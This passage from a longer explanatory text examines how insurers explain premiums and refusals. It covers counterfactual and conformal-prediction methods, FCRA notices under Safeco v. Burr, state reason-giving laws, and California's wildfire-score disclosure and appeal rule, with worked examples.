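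The answer also depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades and asked what each student would have needed for an average prediction. When they used plain squared differences, one student with a previous grade average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4, on a scale that normally stops near 4. They then used absolute differences and divided each by the variable's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it varies between people. With this measure, the student would have needed an entrance exam score of 34.9 instead of 18.3, with the same grade average of 2.7.

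Fernandes Machado and Huang use the Gower distance, which counts a change of category as 1 and a numerical change as a fraction of the variable's range, then averages over all inputs. Every change they allow is a change of category, so the smallest change is the one that alters the fewest inputs. Raising a house above flood level therefore counts the same as moving its contents upstairs. They suggest weighting changes by cost in future work. An insurer would need to do this before calling any recommendation the easiest.

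### Which inputs may change

A useful search suggests only changes the driver can make. It can suggest a different car, but it can't treat age as a choice, and it can increase the number of years since the driver passed the test but not reduce it. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) expresses such limits as constraints on all the inputs together, because one change can force another. In its example, adding two years of account history also adds two years to the customer's age. A driver who waits two years for a better claims record will also be two years older, so a search that changes only the record gives the price for a driver of the wrong age.

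Sometimes no permitted change lowers the premium enough. If the young driver wants to pay €500, changing cars won't achieve that, because the ordinary car still costs €640 to insure. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) proves that one unchangeable input can outweigh everything a person can change, even in a model that only adds up its inputs. The insurer should then tell the customer that no change they can make will reach the target.

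Deciding what people can control also takes judgement. In their motor data, Fernandes Machado and Huang treat the car's age, the driver's credit score and the region as fixed, although people buy newer cars, improve their credit and move house. They also point out that customers who receive equally sound recommendations may differ in their ability to follow them. For example, a homeowner without savings gains little from advice to raise the building.

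A search designed for advice can miss errors in the data. If the insurer has recorded the wrong date of birth for the driver who pays €960, the useful explanation is that an older driver of the same car would pay €480, and a search that holds age fixed can never produce it. Wachter and colleagues consider finding wrong data an important use of counterfactuals, so an insurer that wants to support both advice and complaints should run the search with and without the restrictions. Examiners need some caution with either version, because race may have affected the prediction even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. A counterfactual that changes a person's race does show that the prediction depends on race.

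### Predictions with little data behind them

Fernandes Machado and Huang's main objection to the ordinary search is that the smallest change may lead to a combination of inputs that the model has rarely seen. High-risk customers are often unusual, and a small change leaves them unusual. The model may then predict a large saving only because it has too few similar past cases to predict well.

They illustrate this with another Florida homeowner, whose predicted loss was 46 percent of the insured value. Moving some of the contents to an upper floor lowered the prediction to 31 percent, but the upper limit of the 80 percent prediction interval was 56 percent. They conclude that the reduction may be an artefact of the model's uncertainty. The comparison is slightly biased against the recommendation, because it sets the new upper limit against the original central prediction instead of the original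 upper limit.

Their remedy is a method called split conformal prediction, which uses the model's past errors to put a margin around new predictions. They divide the data at random, using 60 percent to fit the model, 30 percent for calibration and 10 percent for testing. For every calibration case they take the gap between the actual and predicted outcomes and divide it by σ, an estimate of how widely outcomes vary for that kind of customer. They then find the number q that 80 percent of these scaled gaps do not exceed. The upper bound for a recommended set of inputs is

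U(x′) = h(x′) + q · σ(x′)

and they keep the recommendation only if U(x′) is no higher than the target. With invented values of 1.25 for q and 0.20 for σ, a prediction of 0.31 has an upper bound of 0.56. If the target is 0.41, the recommendation fails.

They prove that if customers come from the same population as the calibration data, at most 20 percent of them will both pass this screen and have an outcome above the target. That is a percentage of all customers, so the rate among those who pass can be higher. If half of all customers pass, up to 40 percent of that half could miss the target. If only a fifth pass, the guarantee would still hold even if all of them missed it.

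The guarantee also applies to randomly drawn customers, whereas the search selects combinations for their low predictions. Fernandes Machado and Huang accept that the guarantee does not certify any particular recommendation, and they describe the method as a screening device when applied to one person.

### Flood damage in Florida

The first test of the method used 57,832 flood insurance claims from three events in Florida in 2023 and 2024. A boosted-tree model predicted damage as a share of insured value from eleven inputs. An owner could change three of them: whether the building is elevated, the type of basement and where the contents are. For two high-risk homeowners, the target was a prediction 10 percent below the current one.

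No recommendation passed the strict screen, even at the 80 percent level. Fernandes Machado and Huang therefore relaxed it and favoured recommendations with low upper bounds, whether or not these met the target. For the first owner, the target was about 0.41. Elevating the building and moving contents upstairs gave a prediction of 0.27 and an upper bound of 0.52, compared with an upper bound of 0.56 for moving the contents alone. All eight recommendations they list for the two owners have upper bounds above the target, so none is reliable by the paper's own definition, although the real insurance data show that some are less uncertain than others.

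### Driving habits

The second dataset contains 98,058 synthetic motor policies based on a Canadian programme in which devices recorded how people drove. A GLM predicts the number of claims per year. Drivers could change their rush-hour pattern and whether they had any extreme acceleration or braking. One driver had a predicted frequency of 0.22 claims a year, higher than 99.9 percent of the predictions in the test data. The target was 0.20 claims a year.

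| Change | Predicted frequency | Upper bound | Passes the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 39% | |
| No extreme acceleration | 18% | 35% | No |
| No extreme acceleration or braking | 12% | 24% | No |
| No rush-hour driving or extreme braking | 10% | 20% | Yes |
| Morning instead of evening rush hour, no extreme acceleration or braking | 7% | 18% | Yes |

Fernandes Machado and Huang also compared four existing search methods on 1,000 drivers, after adapting them to hold fixed inputs constant where necessary.

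| Method | How it searches | Valid | Reliable at 80% | Inputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatIf | Finds the closest real customers who meet the target | 100% | 3.34% | 1.48 |
| NICE | Moves towards such a customer one input at a time | 100% | 3.78% | 1.22 |
| MOC | Evolves candidates to balance several goals | 74% | 0.23% | 1.09 |
| DiCE | Evolves a varied set of candidates | 100% | 2.98% | 1.60 |

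At the 95 percent level, the share of recommendations that passed the screen fell to between 0.08 and 1.08 percent. An insurer that adopted the screen would have nothing to recommend to most customers, but it would avoid encouraging changes with doubtful benefits.

Recommendations that passed the screen lowered the predicted frequency by 61.4 percent on average, compared with 25.7 percent without the screen. This larger reduction, which Fernandes Machado and Huang present as an advantage, largely follows from how the screen works. The upper bound lies above the prediction, so a recommendation can pass only if its prediction is well below the target. Those that passed also changed an average of 2.69 of the three inputs drivers could change, compared with 1.40 without the screen, so the screen mostly selected advice to change all three.

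The screen also fits rare claims poorly. Claims come in whole numbers, so an actual outcome below 0.20 in a full year means no claims. If the GLM's prediction of 0.22 is right and claims follow the Poisson distribution it assumes, the probability of no claims is e^(−0.22), or 80 percent, before the driver changes anything. For the rejected recommendation, with a prediction of 0.12, the probability is 89 percent. The screen exists because the model could be wrong, but a customer should not read the 24 percent upper bound as showing that the advice would probably fail.

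The insurer did not need any of the four methods for these drivers. Four rush-hour patterns and two yes-or-no habits give sixteen combinations, so it could price them all and show the customer the list. Fernandes Machado and Huang acknowledge that three changeable inputs leave few combinations to search. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method would work best when customers have dozens of possible changes.

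### Lower predictions, risks and bills

A change that lowers the prediction may not lower the risk. Three of the four flood recommendations selected for their lower uncertainty include a finished basement, and one of those three is for a house that has no basement. This is implausible as flood safety advice, because finishing a basement puts more property within reach of floodwater. Finished basements may be more common in expensive houses, where similar damage is a smaller share of the insured value. The screen cannot detect this problem because it measures only how far outcomes scatter around the predictions, not what causes those outcomes.

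Fernandes Machado and Huang noticed that the model predicted a smaller benefit from elevating a building than from moving its contents. They suspect that it had too few elevated buildings to learn from, since these made up only 14 percent of the training data. An insurer could likewise use implausible recommendations to find faults in its model, but an engineer or actuary should review the model's recommendations before any customer spends money on them. Insurers should take particular care when recommending expensive measures, such as the protections against wildfire damage that California requires them to explain to homeowners. Customers might also report a change, such as moving contents upstairs, without making it.

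The paper also does not calculate what anyone would pay. The flood model covers only the size of a loss after a claim, and the motor model covers only the number of claims. A customer's bill also depends on commercial decisions. In ASIC's survey, 30 percent of customers facing renewal contacted their insurer to query or negotiate the premium, and 31 percent of those obtained a reduction without changing their cover. Five of the eight brands charged 10 to 20 percent more to customers who paid in instalments. Asking for a discount or paying annually can therefore lower the bill without changing the risk, but searching a claims model will not identify either option.

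Even when a quoted saving is correct, the policyholder gets it only if the insurer honours it. In one guide that ASIC reviewed, the insurer reserves the right to change the pricing factors and their relative importance at any time. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a company could contract to give the promised result if the customer meets the conditions within a set period, or could keep using the original model for that customer. An American insurer with filed rates would probably have to include such a guarantee in its filing.

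Unless the insurer guarantees the quoted premium, a model update can make its advice out of date. Suppose the young driver replaces the powerful car, but the insurer has refitted its model and now charges €720 for a young driver of an ordinary car. The saving is then €240 instead of €320. Wachter and colleagues recommend either calculating counterfactuals when the decision is made or archiving the model so they can be calculated later. The insurer should also store the recommendation and its expiry date in the decision record, so that a customer who acted in time can claim the €640 price.

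## Safeco v. Burr and the reasons American insurers must give

Advice on lowering a premium is usually voluntary, but American insurers must sometimes tell customers that a report about them raised the price. The main federal duty comes from the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA), which regulates the agencies that compile credit reports and the businesses that use them. Many American insurers set motor and home premiums partly on credit history. In *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), reproduced by FindLaw, the Supreme Court decided that the duty to notify a customer depends on whether that customer would have paid less if the insurer had ignored the credit score.

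### The federal notice

Under the FCRA, an insurer takes adverse action when it refuses or cancels cover, worsens the terms, or increases any charge for insurance, "existing or applied for". It must notify the consumer if the action is "based in whole or in part on any information contained in a consumer report". Under the current U.S. Code, the insurer must name the agency that supplied the report and state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. It must also tell the consumer about the rights to a free copy of the report within 60 days and to dispute errors in it.

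None of this requires the insurer to explain its own decision. The notice mainly prompts the consumer to check the report for mistakes. Congress later required insurers to disclose any credit score they used and the key factors that lowered it. But the Act defines a credit score as a figure from a tool that lenders use to predict credit behaviour, such as default. An insurer could argue that a score built to predict insurance claims falls outside that definition.

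### Two insurers that sent no notice

GEICO sold motor insurance through four companies. Two offered "preferred" policies at low rates, one offered standard policies and one charged high-risk drivers more. A computer used the application and the credit score to choose the company and the rate. At first GEICO notified every applicant who did not get a preferred policy. Later it notified applicants only if they would have received a cheaper placement with a "neutral" score, meaning one calculated without relying on credit history.

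Ajene Edo applied to GEICO and received a standard policy. A better credit score would have placed him with a preferred company, but a neutral score would have resulted in the same policy, so GEICO sent him no notice. Safeco offered Charles Burr and Shannon Massey rates higher than its best ones and also sent no notice, because it believed that a first quotation could not be an "increase".

All three customers brought proposed class actions alleging wilful violations, which can cost a company $100 to $1,000 per consumer even if nobody proves a loss. For a national insurer, the total can quickly become large. The trial courts ruled for the insurers, but the federal appeals court for the western states reversed both judgments, holding that an insurer must give notice whenever a more favourable report would have produced a lower rate.

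### Four holdings

The Supreme Court first held that a new customer's initial rate can be an increase. It borrowed the government's example of a petrol station owner who charges drivers he dislikes more than the posted price, which is an increase even for a driver who has never stopped there before. The Court also saw no reason to protect renewing customers but not new applicants, since a mistaken credit report can make either pay more.

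It then held that a higher rate is "based on" a report only if the report was a necessary condition for it. If a driving record is so bad that every insurer would charge the highest rate anyway, reading the credit report changes nothing and the insurer owes no notice. Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Ginsburg, disagreed, reasoning that a company that reviews a report and then acts adversely has based its action on the report, whatever it might have done otherwise.

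The government and the customers proposed comparing a customer's rate with the rate available for the best possible score. The Court instead chose GEICO's neutral-score rate as the comparison point, because it had already read the statute as concerned with practical effects. At renewal, the comparison is with the customer's previous rate.

Last, the Court held that wilful violations include reckless ones, and it defined recklessness objectively, as conduct that carries an unjustifiably high risk of harm that is known or obvious. Safeco had misread the statute but was not reckless, because the statute gave no baseline for measuring an increase, a trial judge had accepted Safeco's reading, and neither the appeals courts nor the Federal Trade Commission had given authoritative guidance against it. A company whose reading of the statute is reasonable is not liable for a wilful violation, whatever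 its motives. Consumers can still recover actual losses from a negligent insurer, but a customer who never receives a notice may not know of any loss. The ruling therefore gave insurers a fairly weak incentive to resolve doubts about a notice in the customer's favour.

### The neutral-score test in numbers

Write p(x, s) for the premium of an applicant with characteristics x and credit score s, and n for the neutral score. For a new customer, the insurer owes a notice if

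p(x, s) > p(x, n)

The counterfactuals in the previous section came from a search for the change that would reach a target price. This test fixes the change in advance and asks only whether the price falls. Suppose an insurer charges four otherwise identical applicants these invented premiums:

| Credit history | Premium | Compared with neutral | Notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | $800 | $250 less | No |
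| Mediocre | $1,000 | $50 less | No |
| None (neutral score) | $1,050 | The same | No |
| Poor | $1,300 | $250 more | Yes |

The applicant with the mediocre score pays $200 a year more than the best customers and receives no notice. If the score is mediocre only because the credit agency mixed a stranger's unpaid debt into the applicant's file, the applicant is paying the extra $200 because of an error, and no legally required notice prompts them to check for it. The Court conceded that its test leaves this loophole but said it did not know how often such cases would occur.

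The Court accepted the loophole mainly because it thought too many notices would be worse. It reasoned that if everyone without the best rate received one, people would treat them as junk mail. PropertyCasualty360's *Top Court Grills Credit Score Challengers* (2007) reports that at oral argument Justice Breyer predicted tens of millions of notices and cited a figure from the internet that perhaps 99 percent of consumers have less than perfect credit. Justice Stevens objected that the Court was speculating and should have deferred to the government's view, informed by the Federal Trade Commission, that consumers benefit from notices however common they are. Neither side offered evidence of how many recipients check their reports.

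The same statute takes a middle course for loans, requiring a notice when a borrower's terms are materially worse than the best terms available to "a substantial proportion of consumers". If half of the insurer's customers had excellent credit, a similar rule for insurance would probably require a notice to the applicant who pays $1,000, but not to everyone who narrowly misses the best rate.

The insurer chooses the neutral score, and that choice matters as much as the choice of reference did for Shapley values. Stevens expected neutral scores to be low, because people without a credit history are often poor risks. If this insurer set its neutral premium at $1,300, the applicant with poor credit would no longer get a notice either. But the insurer would then charge people with no history $1,300 too and might lose them to competitors. An insurer that refuses everyone without a credit report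 avoids that problem. Stevens pointed out that its applicants would have had no insurance without their reports, so no price it offers them could count as adverse.

Another oddity is that the renewal rule can require a notice for only one of two customers with the same score and premium. Suppose the customer paying $800 later drops to a mediocre score and the premium rises to $1,000. That customer gets a notice, as the Court acknowledged in a footnote, while the one who started at $1,000 with the same score never did.

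The renewal rule can also leave a customer unaware of a reason altogether. An insurer might charge $1,800 to anyone with either two recent accidents or very poor credit. If an applicant has both, neutral credit would not lower the price, so the insurer owes no notice with the first quotation. Three years later the accidents no longer count, but poor credit alone keeps the premium at $1,800. Because the price has not risen since the previous renewal, the insurer apparently still owes no notice, even though credit is now the only reason for the surcharge. The Court justified the renewal rule by saying that a customer who has already learned about the credit report needn't be told again, but this customer was never told.

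With a complex model, the insurer must also decide how to calculate the price without credit. It could keep the model and insert a neutral value, as GEICO did with its own system, or fit a new model without credit. In a new model, other inputs, such as past late payments to the insurer, might capture some of credit's effect. If the first method gives $1,050 and the second $960, an applicant paying $1,000 gets a notice only under the second. The Court approved GEICO's comparison without having to choose between these methods. The decision record should therefore include the method, any neutral value and the comparison price.

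### Specific reasons under state law

State laws come closer to requiring an explanation of the decision itself. Many follow a template known as Model 670. The NAIC's *Insurance Information and Privacy Protection Model Act* (2020), a working draft of revisions to the template, shows the existing text beside suggested edits and comments. Massachusetts has enacted the template with small changes. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Adverse underwriting decision*, an insurer must give "the specific reason for the adverse underwriting decision in writing" or tell the applicant how to get it.

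The applicant then has 90 business days to make a written request, and the insurer has 21 business days to answer. The answer must include "the specific items of personal and privileged information that support such reason" and, with some exceptions, the name and address of whoever supplied them. The insurer can withhold privileged items if it reasonably suspects fraud. Model 670 also lets people ask for corrections. An insurer that refuses must explain why, and the person can file a short statement of disagreement that stays with the disputed information.

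The supporting items are the most useful part of this duty. "Adverse driving record" is hard to dispute, while "at-fault accident on 3 March 2025, reported by your previous insurer" gives the applicant a date and a source to challenge. Minnesota Statutes' *Reasons for Adverse Underwriting Decisions* goes further and requires the insurer to send the specific reasons without waiting for a request. The insurer can either include the supporting items and their sources or tell the applicant that they are available on request.

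Under the template, a higher rate in property and casualty insurance, which includes motor and home cover, counts as adverse only if it is based on information that differs from what the applicant provided. A 20-year-old who states their age correctly and is charged more because of it has no right to reasons under this provision. The template also covers only insurance for personal, family or household needs, so Maple Street Market could not use it to demand an explanation for being refused cover. The FCRA's definition of a consumer report has a similar limit.

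States have also adopted Model 670 unevenly. A chart of state laws, the NAIC's *Insurance Information and Privacy Protection Model Act* (2024), lists Maine, Massachusetts and Minnesota among the states that have adopted the model. Kansas adopted only the parts on adverse underwriting, and the chart shows no activity in Michigan or Missouri. A draft revision of another model, the NAIC's *Privacy of Consumer Financial and Health Information Regulation* (2026), has a section on access and correction, but no section heading mentions reasons for adverse decisions. A state that replaced Model 670 with this regulation would probably need to preserve the duty to give reasons elsewhere in its law.

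### The main factors behind a credit-based decision

A separate group of state laws deals with credit scores. Many follow a template, the *Model Act Regarding Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance*. NCOIL, an association of state legislators, first adopted it in 2002 and readopted it in November 2025. The Louisiana Department of Insurance's *Report on insurers' practice of credit scoring* gives an older count of 28 states that had adopted it in some form.

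Insurance Journal's *Most States Opt for Limited Regulation of Insurance Scoring* (2003) summarizes its main duties. Insurers must notify consumers of an adverse action based on credit information and name up to four main factors behind it. They must also recalculate the premium of a customer whose credit report turns out to be wrong, since correcting the report does little for the customer if the old premium stays in place. The NAIC's *Use of Credit Reports/Scoring in Underwriting* (2025) describes one state's version as requiring "up to four specific reasons that were the primary influences of the adverse decision".

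Minnesota instead requires the insurer to state "the primary reason or reasons for the credit score", which may not be the reasons for the decision. For example, an applicant's score can be low because of high card balances, while the insurer refuses cover mostly because of two burglary claims. If the insurer reports only the balances, it describes the score accurately, but the applicant will misunderstand the refusal. Minnesota's general duty to give specific reasons should fill that gap, since it applies to the whole decision.

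### New York and data from outside vendors

These laws mostly predate insurers' use of aerial photographs, shopping records and other outside data. New York's Department of Financial Services addressed such data in Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, which it adopted on 11 July 2024 after consulting on a January proposal. According to Foley & Lardner (2024), the letter covers insurers authorized in New York, health maintenance organizations and the state's own insurance fund, among others. Much of it concerns discrimination. According to Alston & Bird (2024), insurers must document a three-step assessment before they use artificial intelligence or outside consumer data in underwriting or pricing.

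The letter also says what insurers should tell applicants. When an insurer refuses someone or charges more, its notice should disclose whether it uses artificial intelligence in underwriting or pricing and whether it uses data about the person from outside vendors. The notice should say that the person can request the specific data behind the decision, and whom to contact. The reasons should identify the information the insurer relied on and its specific source.

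Suppose an insurer refuses to cover a homeowner because a vendor rated the roof poorly from an aerial photograph. Giving "our property model" as the reason would not meet this standard. If the insurer names the vendor, the rating and the photograph, the owner can show that a builder replaced the roof a month after the photograph was taken. Several regulators wanted a similar requirement in Model 670. One comment in the 2020 draft requests an amendment clarifying that merely referring to a report or a risk-scoring model is not enough.

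New York does not let an insurer excuse vague reasons by saying that its vendor's algorithm is secret. The insurer made the decision and chose the vendor, so it must explain the decision. Otherwise an insurer could avoid giving reasons by buying a model instead of building one. According to an autumn 2026 overview on Mondaq, insurers are generally accountable under American state law for the outside models they use, and may pass documentation and audit duties on to vendors by contract.

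GEICO's agreement with its credit information providers shows that such contracts are feasible. It gave GEICO the scores and the facts that had significantly influenced them, but not the credit reports. A vendor can supply an applicant's data and the decisive facts without publishing its formula. If the vendor refuses, the insurer has to find another product or accept that it cannot give adequate reasons.

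The letter's legal force is less certain than its wording. According to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *NYSDFS Issues Final Circular for Insurers on Artificial Intelligence and External Data* (2024), the department issued it as guidance, and it signals enforcement priorities. An insurer could therefore argue that the underlying statutes require less. The Mondaq overview still groups New York with the states that have gone beyond the NAIC's common guidance, and mentions no amendment to the letter or penalty under it. But the overview deals mostly with national developments, so the omission is only weak evidence that there have been none.

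### What a short list leaves out

A list of four factors doesn't show how much they affect the premium. Suppose poor credit adds $100 to an older driver's premium and $400 to a young driver's. Both could receive the same four credit factors in the same order, even though the young driver would save four times as much by fixing them. Like Shapley values, the list also doesn't show that $300 of the young driver's increase comes from the combination of poor credit and youth. An insurer could solve much of this by also stating the premium with a neutral credit score, which it already has to calculate to decide whether a notice is due.

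The factors may also answer a different question from the one that triggered the notice. Imagine a score with two parts:

| | Best possible | Neutral | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Age of accounts | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Total | 160 | 110 | 90 |

The applicant scores below neutral, so the insurer must send a notice if the lower score raises the premium. The whole shortfall comes from the age of the accounts. But if the vendor ranks factors by points lost against the best possible score, balances come first with 40 points and account age second with 30. The notice would lead with a factor on which the applicant is no worse than neutral. State laws that require the "primary influences" need to specify the baseline for comparison, or insurers should state it in the notice.

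The wording of the factors is another weakness. The consumer group CEJ (2009) objected that the NCOIL template lets insurers use the industry's standard explanations, and said the template's disclosure requirements lack substantive content. An applicant who reads a standard phrase such as "too many recently opened accounts" can tell which part of the report mattered, but not which accounts counted or how many would have been acceptable.

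Legislators have tried to improve on this. Under an October 2022 draft of NCOIL's *Insurance Underwriting Transparency Model Act* (2022), "poor insurance score" does not count as an explanation. NCOIL adopted the Act in 2023. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *NCOIL Adopts Insurance Underwriting Transparency Model Act*, it applies to material changes to motor and home policies, such as a cancellation or a premium increase of more than 10 percent. It covers reasons unrelated to credit, but a customer whose premium rises by 9 percent every year could go without an explanation indefinitely.

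A reason can be true and specific yet give the applicant nothing to correct. An applicant whose accounts are all two years old can't dispute "short credit history" and can only wait for the accounts to age. The federal notice does little for this applicant, because its purpose is to uncover errors in credit reports. The applicant may still benefit from knowing that credit raised the price, since another insurer might give it less weight. But someone who thinks it unfair to charge more for a short credit history has no error to dispute with the credit bureau, and must take that complaint to the insurer or the state regulator.

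## California's wildfire scores and the right to appeal them

Property owners in California can dispute a wildfire score with the insurer that used it, whereas the credit laws mostly send customers with a mistaken score back to the credit bureau. Wildfire scores rate the danger fire poses to a particular building, and insurers often buy them from specialist companies. The California Department of Insurance proposed a right to appeal these scores in 2018. At the department's 2020 hearing on wildfire insurance, many consumers testified that they had not known their scores existed and could not appeal mistakes, according to a department statement reproduced by United Policyholders, a nonprofit that advises homeowners.

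The resulting rule is section 2644.9 of title 10 of the California Code of Regulations. It took effect on 14 October 2022, and insurers had 180 days, until April 2023, to set up the disclosures and appeals. The final text appears in the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2022). The rule applies to homes and businesses whose insurance price depends on wildfire risk, so Maple Street Market could use it too if it were in California.

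### What the insurer must disclose

Whenever the insurer sends a score, it must state the range of possible scores, where the property falls in that range and how the score affects the premium. It must also explain in detail why the property received the score and name the features that influenced it, which in effect requires a faithful explanation.

The insurer must then list the measures that would lower the score and the premium reduction for each. The regulation names ten property measures that every insurer must reward. Five concern the surroundings, such as clearing everything combustible within five feet of the building or removing sheds within thirty feet. The other five concern the building, such as a fire-rated roof or fire-resistant vents. Insurers must also reward two community designations. Because the list is fixed, the insurer does not need a counterfactual search to identify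 the measures.

The California Department of Insurance's *FAQ* (2025) requires insurers to state the savings in actual dollars, not averages or ranges. The amounts can be tiny, since an insurer that calculates a credit below $1 need only round it up to $1. A dollar figure at least lets the owner see when a measure is worth taking for safety rather than for the premium.

Applicants must receive the score within 15 days of submitting a completed application. Existing customers must receive it at least 45 days before a renewal and at least 75 days before a non-renewal, in which the insurer lets the policy end. An owner who has completed a mitigation measure can ask for a revised score and must receive it within 30 days.

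### One house from notice to recalculated premium

In this invented example, a house in the Sierra foothills has a policy that renews on 1 December 2026. In a notice dated 12 October, the insurer gives the house a wildfire score of 72 on a scale from 1 to 100, where higher is worse. For that score, the filed formula multiplies the basic premium of $2,000 by 1.60 to get $3,200. The insurer names a steep slope and dense brush as the main reasons for the score. It offers savings of $96 for clearing the five feet around the house and $64 for fitting fire-resistant vents.

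The house stands on nearly level ground, but the company that supplied the score placed the house's map pin on a ridge at the top of the drive, so the model used the wrong slope. On 20 October the owner appeals and encloses a survey map. An owner can also appeal by telephone, or through an agent or broker, who has five days to forward the appeal. The insurer must acknowledge this appeal by 30 October and send a written decision by 19 November. The insurer has the supplier move the pin, and the score falls to 58, which has a multiplier of 1.40 in the formula.

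The owner also clears the five-foot zone. The insurer may ask for proof, but if it requires an inspection, it must offer a free one, and it must accept an inspection by the fire department.

| | Original notice | After the appeal | After clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 72 | 58 | 58 |
| Basic premium times factor | $3,200 | $2,800 | $2,800 |
| Discount for clearing (3%) | | | −$84 |
| Premium | $3,200 | $2,800 | $2,716 |

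The discount is $84 rather than the promised $96 because it is a percentage of a premium that has since fallen. The saving from new vents likewise drops from $64 to $56 a year. If the vents cost $1,500, the owner would need about 27 years to recover that money through lower premiums.

Clearing the ground did not change the score. According to the FAQ, insurers should reward the mandatory measures through separate discounts rather than through the score, so an owner can do the work and receive the discount but get the same score the next year. When an owner appeals, the insurer must take completed work into account but does not have to lower the score.

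The procedure has other weak points. If the owner had appealed on 20 November, the decision would have been due on 20 December, after the policy had renewed at $3,200, and the regulation does not mention refunds. The insurer also decides the appeal. The regulation requires a "reconsideration" but not a visit to the house or a check of the supplier's data, so an insurer could rerun the same model with the same wrong slope and confirm the score.

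An owner who loses an appeal can ask the Department of Insurance for help, and the insurer must mention this in its reply. But the department will have trouble checking the score unless the decision record contains the map coordinates, the date of any aerial image and the values that the model used.

### Refusal and non-renewal

The regulation mainly covers prices. An owner who receives a score 75 days before a non-renewal and appeals at once should have an answer about 45 days before the cover ends. But the owner can appeal only the score, and the insurer does not have to renew the policy even if the appeal lowers it. The insurer also has to disclose a score only if it affects the premium. An insurer that uses one score to set prices and another to decide whom to insure could apparently withhold the second. The same limits apply to an applicant whom the insurer refuses.

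United Policyholders' *Is this the solution to California's soaring insurance price* reports that Allstate, Farmers and State Farm cited modelled wildfire scores in rate filings as the basis for not renewing policies. In 2019 Allstate made a policy ineligible for renewal if its score from the modelling company CoreLogic was above certain thresholds. If the insurer of the invented house did not renew policies with scores above 50, the owner could correct the slope, clear the ground and earn an $84 discount, but the insurer would still not renew the policy.

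Consumer groups objected to this before the state adopted the rule. Consumer Watchdog (2021), a California advocacy group, joined two other organizations in asking for disclosure and appeal rights over the criteria for eligibility and non-renewal. Consumer Watchdog (2022) later called the omission a "nonrenewal loophole" and predicted that insurers would refuse to write policies rather than provide the discounts.

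Many Californians have since lost ordinary cover. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Even low-risk homes are caught up in California's climate-driven insurance crisis* (2026), enrolment in the FAIR Plan, the state's insurer of last resort, rose 43 percent between September 2024 and December 2025. A Bloomberg analysis found that 14 percent of the plan's policies covered properties in largely urban areas with low fire risk. Insurers had stronger reasons to withdraw, including catastrophic fires and slow approval of higher rates, so these figures do not confirm Consumer Watchdog's prediction. They do show that many owners' problem is finding an insurer at all, which an appeal about price does little to solve.

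In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1301, a law on the non-renewal of homeowners' policies. Its sponsor, Senator Ben Allen, had argued that many non-renewal notices gave only vague reasons (*Coverage for smoke damage, money for protecting homes passed*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). *Newsom signs fire insurance reforms but vetoes two bills addressing complaints* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that insurers must give homeowners clear reasons for not renewing a policy, generally 90 days in advance, and a chance to remedy any problems. Alin (2026), in *New California Law Protects Homeowners From Losing Insurance*, describes the 90 days as time to fix the problems or find another insurer.

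This should help existing customers much more than an appeal against the score alone, though both accounts describe a law that covers policies insurers drop, not applicants they turn away. The two sets of deadlines are also poorly aligned. If an insurer sends its reasons 90 days before the policy ends but the score only 75 days before, the owner loses 15 days in which they might have used the score to see what to fix.

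### Scores from outside vendors

An insurer that buys its scores must provide the same explanation as one that calculates them. It must also give the model to the regulator with its rate application. The regulation opens any model submitted this way to public inspection, even if the vendor claims it is a trade secret. The department's later FAQ requires insurers to publish only enough information and data to review the model's inputs and outputs for mitigation discounts, not the model itself.

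Neither document clearly entitles an owner to the raw data about the property. Braue raised this in *Investigating Risk Score* on United Policyholders' website, and a volunteer expert replied that insurers did not have to release the specific property data behind a score. The expert suggested asking for the data in an appeal and contacting the department if the insurer refused. An insurer might therefore cite "dense brush near the house" in the required explanation without providing the photograph that would show whose brush it was and when the picture was taken.

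Consumer Watchdog's *George Braue* (2025) describes a homeowner in Orinda, east of San Francisco, who paid less than $2,000 a year for insurance until his insurer left the state. In July 2024 he joined the FAIR Plan, which charged him $8,500 for fire cover alone. It used two scores from the vendor ZestyAI, a 4 out of 10 for the probability of exposure to wildfire and a 9 for the property's vulnerability. Braue and his neighbours had cleared brush extensively, but the FAIR Plan gave no date for the satellite images, so he could not tell whether they showed the land before or after the work.

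In August Braue emailed to ask for the data. In December the FAIR Plan acknowledged an "appeal" that he said he had never made. A few days later it rejected the appeal and confirmed the scores for a property in Valley Springs that he did not own. If his email counted as an appeal, the regulation required a decision by early September, about three months before he received one. He complained to the Department of Insurance about how the case was handled, again without success, and still had not received the data.

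He then bought a policy for about $6,000 from an insurer that the state does not license. According to the FAQ, the regulation is mandatory only for licensed insurers, so he probably gave up his right to an explanation and an appeal in exchange for the lower price.

The account comes from an advocacy group that campaigns against insurers' use of such models, and one case cannot show how common these failures are. Still, anyone who compared the address on the file with the one in the email would have caught the main error, and a formal review adds very little if the reviewer does not make that comparison.

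### What is known about appeals

The department does not appear to publish the number of appeals or their outcomes. The regulation does not require insurers to report totals, and they must send rejected appeals to the department only when it asks for them. The public therefore cannot tell whether owners usually win or whether some vendors' scores fail more often than others.

The California Department of Insurance's *California Consumer Complaint Study* (2025) lists justified complaints against large home insurers by company and year. It counts one against USAA General Indemnity in 2024, for example, and three against United Services Automobile Association. These totals do not separate disputes about wildfire scores from other complaints. They would also leave out owners who accepted the insurer's rejection and never complained to the state.

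The California Department of Insurance's *Progress report on wildfires and insurance* claims that discounts are available to two in five consumers and reach 20 percent for fire-hardened homes. These figures describe what insurers offer, but they don't show how many owners receive the discounts or get a mistaken score corrected. To judge whether appeals work, the department would need at least the number of appeals, the number of changed scores and the reason for each change, broken down by insurer and vendor.

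### Colorado's law

Colorado had a similar problem. Its insurance commissioner, Michael Conway, doubted that the wildfire model most insurers used produced accurate scores, according to the law firm Hall & Evans. *Law to Save Coloradans Money on Property Insurance Goes Into Effect* (EIN Presswire, 2026) quotes a sponsor who said that owners had invested in mitigation and received no discounts. The legislature responded with *House Bill 25-1182* (Colorado General Assembly, 2025), which applies to policies issued or renewed from 1 July 2026.

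| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
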